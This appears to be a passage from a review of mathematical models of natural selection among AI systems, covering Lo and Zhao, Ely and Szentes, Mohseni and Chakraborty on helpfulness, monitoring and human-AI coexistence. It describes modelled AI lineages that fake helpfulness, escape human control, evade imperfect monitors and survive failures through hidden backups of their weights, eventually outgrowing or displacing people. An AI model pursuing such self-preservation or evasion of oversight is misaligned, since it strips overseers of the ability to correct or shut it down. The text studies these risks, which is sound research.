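Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, ask whether natural selection would favour helpful AI. They model competing lineages, each made up of copies that share weights and follow the same policy. The copies can be commercial systems, which multiply when companies deploy more of them, or agents that copy themselves. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from a few months to a year, a self-directed copy spends everything it earns on further copies, while a helpful copy spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people and so leaves fewer successors.

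Occasionally a whole lineage fails at once, perhaps because of a fault in the shared weights or a coordinated shutdown. Its copies then continue only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself. People try to restore the helpful copies, and they restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they tell the two apart.

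Let *f* be the share of a lineage's copies that help, and *m* the number of successors that a self-directed copy leaves in an ordinary cycle. Let *h* be the number of successors a copy leaves if people restore it after a failure, and *g* the number it leaves through the lineage's own efforts. The average number of successors per copy is then

$$\text{ordinary cycle: } m(1-cf) \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } g+h\left[(1-s)+(2s-1)f\right]$$

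If failures happen in a fraction *p* of cycles, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$(1-p)\log\left[m(1-cf)\right]+p\log\left[g+h\left((1-s)+(2s-1)f\right)\right]$$

The logarithms are there because populations grow by multiplication. A lineage that multiplies by 1.5 in each of fifty cycles and by zero in the next has no copies left, even though its average multiplier is well above 1.

Suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles, helping costs 10% of a copy's earnings, and *m* is 1.5. Suppose also that people judge perfectly and fully restore every helpful copy (*h* = 1), and that the lineage cannot restore itself (*g* = 0).

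| Share of copies that help | Successors per copy, ordinary cycle | Successors per copy, failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 39.4% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.50 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 34.2% |

The lineage that helps with a fifth of its copies grows fastest in the long run. It ends each ordinary cycle 2% smaller than it would if none of its copies helped, but a fifth of its copies survive each failure. After 100 cycles it would typically outnumber a fully helpful lineage of the same starting size by about 170 to one. The wholly self-directed lineage would outgrow both until its first failure, but it has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 cycles without one.

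For selection to favour helping, people must direct their help at the copies that helped them, but an AI does not have to care about people or plan ahead. Making society richer in general is not enough, because rival lineages share the gain, just as rival agents shared the benefit when one agent passed up a fraud. If people restored copies at random, selection would favour copies that did not help.

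The insurance is also worth less when failures are rare, so in this model more reliable AI would be less helpful. With perfect judgement and no self-restoration, the best share of copies that help is *p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 100%. If engineers cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, that share would fall from 20% to 5%.

### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must be

When people make mistakes or a lineage can partly restore itself, the share that selection favours becomes

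$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+g/h}{2s-1}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With the same failure rate and cost as before, it gives these results:

| Accuracy of people's judgement | AI cannot restore itself | AI restores itself 10% as well as people can | 20% as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

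Helping lasts only if people judge correctly more than about 86% of the time, even when AI depends on them completely. Once a lineage can restore itself a little over 20% as well as people can, helping disappears however good people's judgement is.

These limits assume that copies in the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies with identical weights might all make the same choice, which would prevent a lineage from spreading its risk. Lo and Zhao derive a separate formula for that case. With the same figures and perfect judgement, it implies that helping would no longer benefit a lineage once it could restore itself just 0.6% as well as people can.

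People could do better by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary cycles, for example with extra computing power. At 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal output would make up for what a copy loses by helping. Selection would then favour lineages whose copies always help, even if failures were very rare.

### How selection can erode both conditions

A lineage could spend its earnings on its own backups instead of on helping people. At 95% accuracy, with the other figures unchanged, each unit spent on helping brings nine units of restoration from people. Once a unit spent on backup data centres brings more than nine, selection favours lineages that spend only on backups, and the helpful share falls abruptly from 15% to zero.

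AI can also become less dependent without any new technology. Suppose that people can fully restore a million copies after a failure, that they judge perfectly, and that any lineage can restore 1% of its copies by itself. If the AI population grows to about 20 million, each copy gets so little help from people that helping them in return is no longer worthwhile. Failures may temporarily push the population back below that level, but with these figures it can grow without people's help, so it eventually stays above 20 million permanently.

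Accurate judgement may not last either, because evaluating AI takes effort and people who skip the work enjoy most of the same benefits. If AI cannot restore itself and careless people restore copies at random, more than 71% of people would have to judge perfectly before selection favoured any helping. If careful people get enough of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread once it is common, but dies out if too few people start with it.

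In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit carefulness, and it declines because careless people have more children. That is hard to take literally, since people can learn a habit in a week and governments can pay inspectors. But free riding can happen without inheritance. A cloud company that skipped expensive checks on its customers could undercut competitors that made them and take their business.

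People could instead restrict any copies they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao give an example in which evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful copies grow fastest only if the restriction removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's successors. If it removes less, openly self-directed copies grow faster. If it removes more, helpful copies lose so many successors to mistaken restrictions that copies faking helpfulness outgrow them.

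Any helpfulness that control produces can also fade when control ends. If people then restored copies at random, and helping reduced a lineage's reproduction by 5% per cycle, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one would fall to about 8% of its starting value within 50 cycles. Those 50 cycles could fit within a single human generation.

### Why some helpfulness may not be enough

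The helpful share that makes an AI lineage grow fastest has no necessary connection with the share that people need. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population with an equation of this form:

$$\text{growth rate of people}=G+E\left[fb-(1-f)d\right]$$

*G* is how fast the human population would grow without AI, *b* is the benefit from helpful copies, and *d* is the damage from self-directed ones. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the ratio of AI to people.

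Suppose that *G* is 0.2 per generation, *b* and *d* are both 1, and *E* can rise from zero to 1. If 20% of copies help, the term in square brackets is −0.6. The human population grows until exposure reaches a third, and then shrinks. At full exposure, it loses about a third of its members each generation, and more than 40% of copies would have to help for it to keep growing. A lineage that helps 20% of the time could therefore win the competition among AIs and still drive the human population towards zero, provided that AI could outgrow people without human help.

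The two populations can also reinforce each other's success or failure. More people can restore more AI, which makes helping people more valuable, and more help lets the human population grow. The same loop can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from one starting point where the outcome was uncertain. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough to sustain human growth within ten human generations. Of the two runs they show in detail, AI failed five times during the first human generation in the one where people flourished, and only once in the one where people declined. Frequent failures held back the AI population, which gave people time to increase.

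### AI that cannot restore itself

In the model, the human population cannot fall to zero if AI has no way to restore itself. With fewer people to make repairs, each failure destroys more of the AI population. A smaller AI population does less damage to people, so their numbers can recover. In this case, AI is like the island cats that ate only birds and went hungry when birds became scarce. In one simulated run, the human population declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again.

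This is real protection, but it permits enormous losses. Lo and Zhao prove only that human numbers do not dwindle to nothing. Their equations allow a population to recover however small it gets, but a real population of a few hundred scattered people could die out by bad luck. The protection also depends on failures continuing and on an upper limit to the harm that AI can do.

A very small amount of self-restoration could remove it. With failures in 2% of cycles and 50% growth in each of the others, an AI population could outgrow people without their help if about one copy in 300 million survived each failure on its own. Failures are 50 cycles apart on average, long enough for one copy to become several hundred million. A few hidden backups of the weights, with some way to restart them, might therefore be enough.

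### Companies that use AI to produce AI

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which AI runs production. Companies own all the machines, trade them on an open market and decide how much electricity each one gets from a fixed total supply. The software on each machine determines how many new machines that machine builds before it starts making goods for people, and the software copies itself onto every new machine.

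Suppose that a machine lasts for one round and gets enough electricity to produce three units of output. The software that serves people best uses one unit to make a replacement and two to make consumer goods. A small copying error then creates software that makes 1.05 machines instead of one. After 100 rounds, this version has multiplied more than 130-fold, while the original has only replaced itself. As machines become more numerous, each gets less electricity, and software that puts still more output into new machines can spread in turn. This can continue until each machine gets only enough electricity to produce one unit, which it uses to make another machine, leaving nothing for people.

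Market prices could keep faulty software from spreading if buyers understood the software perfectly. Buyers would then pay nothing for machines that make too many copies of themselves, so owners would have no reason to give those machines enough electricity to multiply.

Ely and Szentes prove that this protection fails if buyers' measure of what a machine produced is even slightly imperfect. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 machines in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. Buyers treat any reading above 1.1 as proof of a fault and destroy all the machines that came from that producer.

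- A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives such a reading 12.5% of the time. It leaves 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, surviving copies on average, so its software dies out.
- A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives one only 0.5% of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, surviving copies, so its software spreads.

For a small enough fault, the risk of detection falls faster than the gain from extra copying. The only stable competitive equilibrium is therefore one in which human consumption falls to "catastrophic levels", which in the model means zero. Supply still equals demand in every market at this equilibrium.

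The theorem identifies where the economy can settle, but not how fast it would get there. In the example, the most successful faulty software doubles its share about every 140 rounds. If the measure were ten times as accurate, the doubling time under the same punishment would be about 14,000 rounds. Better monitoring could therefore greatly slow the spread of faulty software, even though it could not make the efficient economy stable.

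The result also needs errors close to the limit to be very rare. If all errors up to a sharp limit were equally likely, accurate monitoring and harsh punishment could stop even slight faults. A more practical objection is that prices are the only defence in this economy. Installing clean software on every new machine would break the chain of inheritance, whether a company chose to do it or a law required it, but Ely and Szentes assume that people cannot modify the software. Their closest present-day example is using AI to train further AI, where people may find it hard to tell what a new system has inherited from the old one.

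Lo and Zhao's model can work despite some mistakes because each copy either helps or doesn't, which keeps the chance of catching a self-directed copy constant. Ely and Szentes allow faults of any size, and the smallest are the hardest to detect.

Mohseni adds direct punishment. If AIs that care about people leave 20% of their resources to humans, selfish variants gain that 20% by keeping everything. They spread unless punishment takes at least that much from them on average. Monitors that catch 80% of selfish variants and take half of their resources impose an average loss of 40%, which is enough to stop the spread. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as selfishness spreads. In this example, selfish variants die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. People who use AI to police other AI would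 therefore do better to choose monitors from outside the population being monitored.

### Brakes on a mutual boom

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion by treating mutualism as a question of balance between boosts and brakes. The full model tracks people's material security, trust and social acceptance, as well as the development of AI. A version with one variable for people, *H*, and one for AI, *A*, shows the main condition:

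$$\frac{dH}{dt}=b-qH+kA \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}=b-qA+kH$$

Here *b* is outside support, *q* is how strongly each side limits itself, and *k* is how much each boosts the other. With *b* and *q* both set to 1, the two sides settle at 2 if *k* is 0.5, and at 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1.1, a rise in one side causes a larger rise in the other, and both keep growing unless some other limit stops them. Allesina and Tang's mutualists needed strong self-limitation for the same reason.

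Government oversight acts as a brake in the full model, so the finding that it makes coexistence more stable follows from how Chakraborty wrote the equations. Chakraborty also uses "coexistence equilibrium" for any state in which the variables stop changing, so a proof that the system reaches one does not show that people do well there.

Chakraborty simulated 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial oversight. People and AI both flourished in 52.5% of them, AI came to dominate in 40.5%, and the two were stuck in a relationship of little benefit to either in the other 7%. Domination mostly occurred when AI was highly developed at the start. These percentages depend on the starting points chosen for the simulations, so they are not odds for the real world.

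Chakraborty also compared levels of oversight on an index of coexistence. Moderate oversight scored 0.99. With no oversight, AI dominated and the score fell to 0.32. Very heavy oversight prevented domination but also suppressed useful AI development, and it scored 0.35.

### Quantities nobody has measured

The proofs in these papers are conditional, and nobody has measured the quantities that determine which case applies to real AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, the most important quantity may be the rate of failures that would wipe out every copy in a lineage unless someone restored it. Lo and Zhao know of no record of such failures. They also assume values for the harm and benefit that AI brings to human population growth.

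To see how much this uncertainty matters, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI could not restore itself, an assumption that favours helping. Selection produced enough helpfulness to sustain human growth in 2.4% of the combinations. When they chose more favourable ranges for failures, accuracy, cost and the amount of help people need, the share rose to 99.7%. Adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal output to the original ranges raised it to 36.4%. These results mainly show how strongly the answer depends on the inputs, though they also suggest that rewards could make a large difference.

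The other models have similar gaps. Ely and Szentes had no data on how often copying errors make AI more inclined to reproduce, or on how well buyers could detect such errors. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but this might not happen if new tasks for people kept appearing. Chakraborty calls the simulations tests of a simplified model and acknowledges that researchers would first have to find ways to measure its variables. None of the four models includes a minimum group size for growth like the one Crawley and Tanaka describe.

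Lo and Zhao, Ely and Szentes, and Mohseni (in the part on punishment) all assume that AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster. Boudry and Friederich dispute this for AI whose reproduction people control, because people can select for obedience. Mohseni's model can account for this objection if a developer's decision to retire a selfish system counts as a punishment. The disagreement is then a practical one about how reliably developers would notice such systems.

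In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, propose judging the risk from AI by indicators from theoretical ecology, and derive three from models of populations and ecosystems. Mohseni suggests monitoring what share of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people. This share could be easier to estimate than an AI's intentions, and a steady fall in it would give some warning that people were losing their bargaining position.
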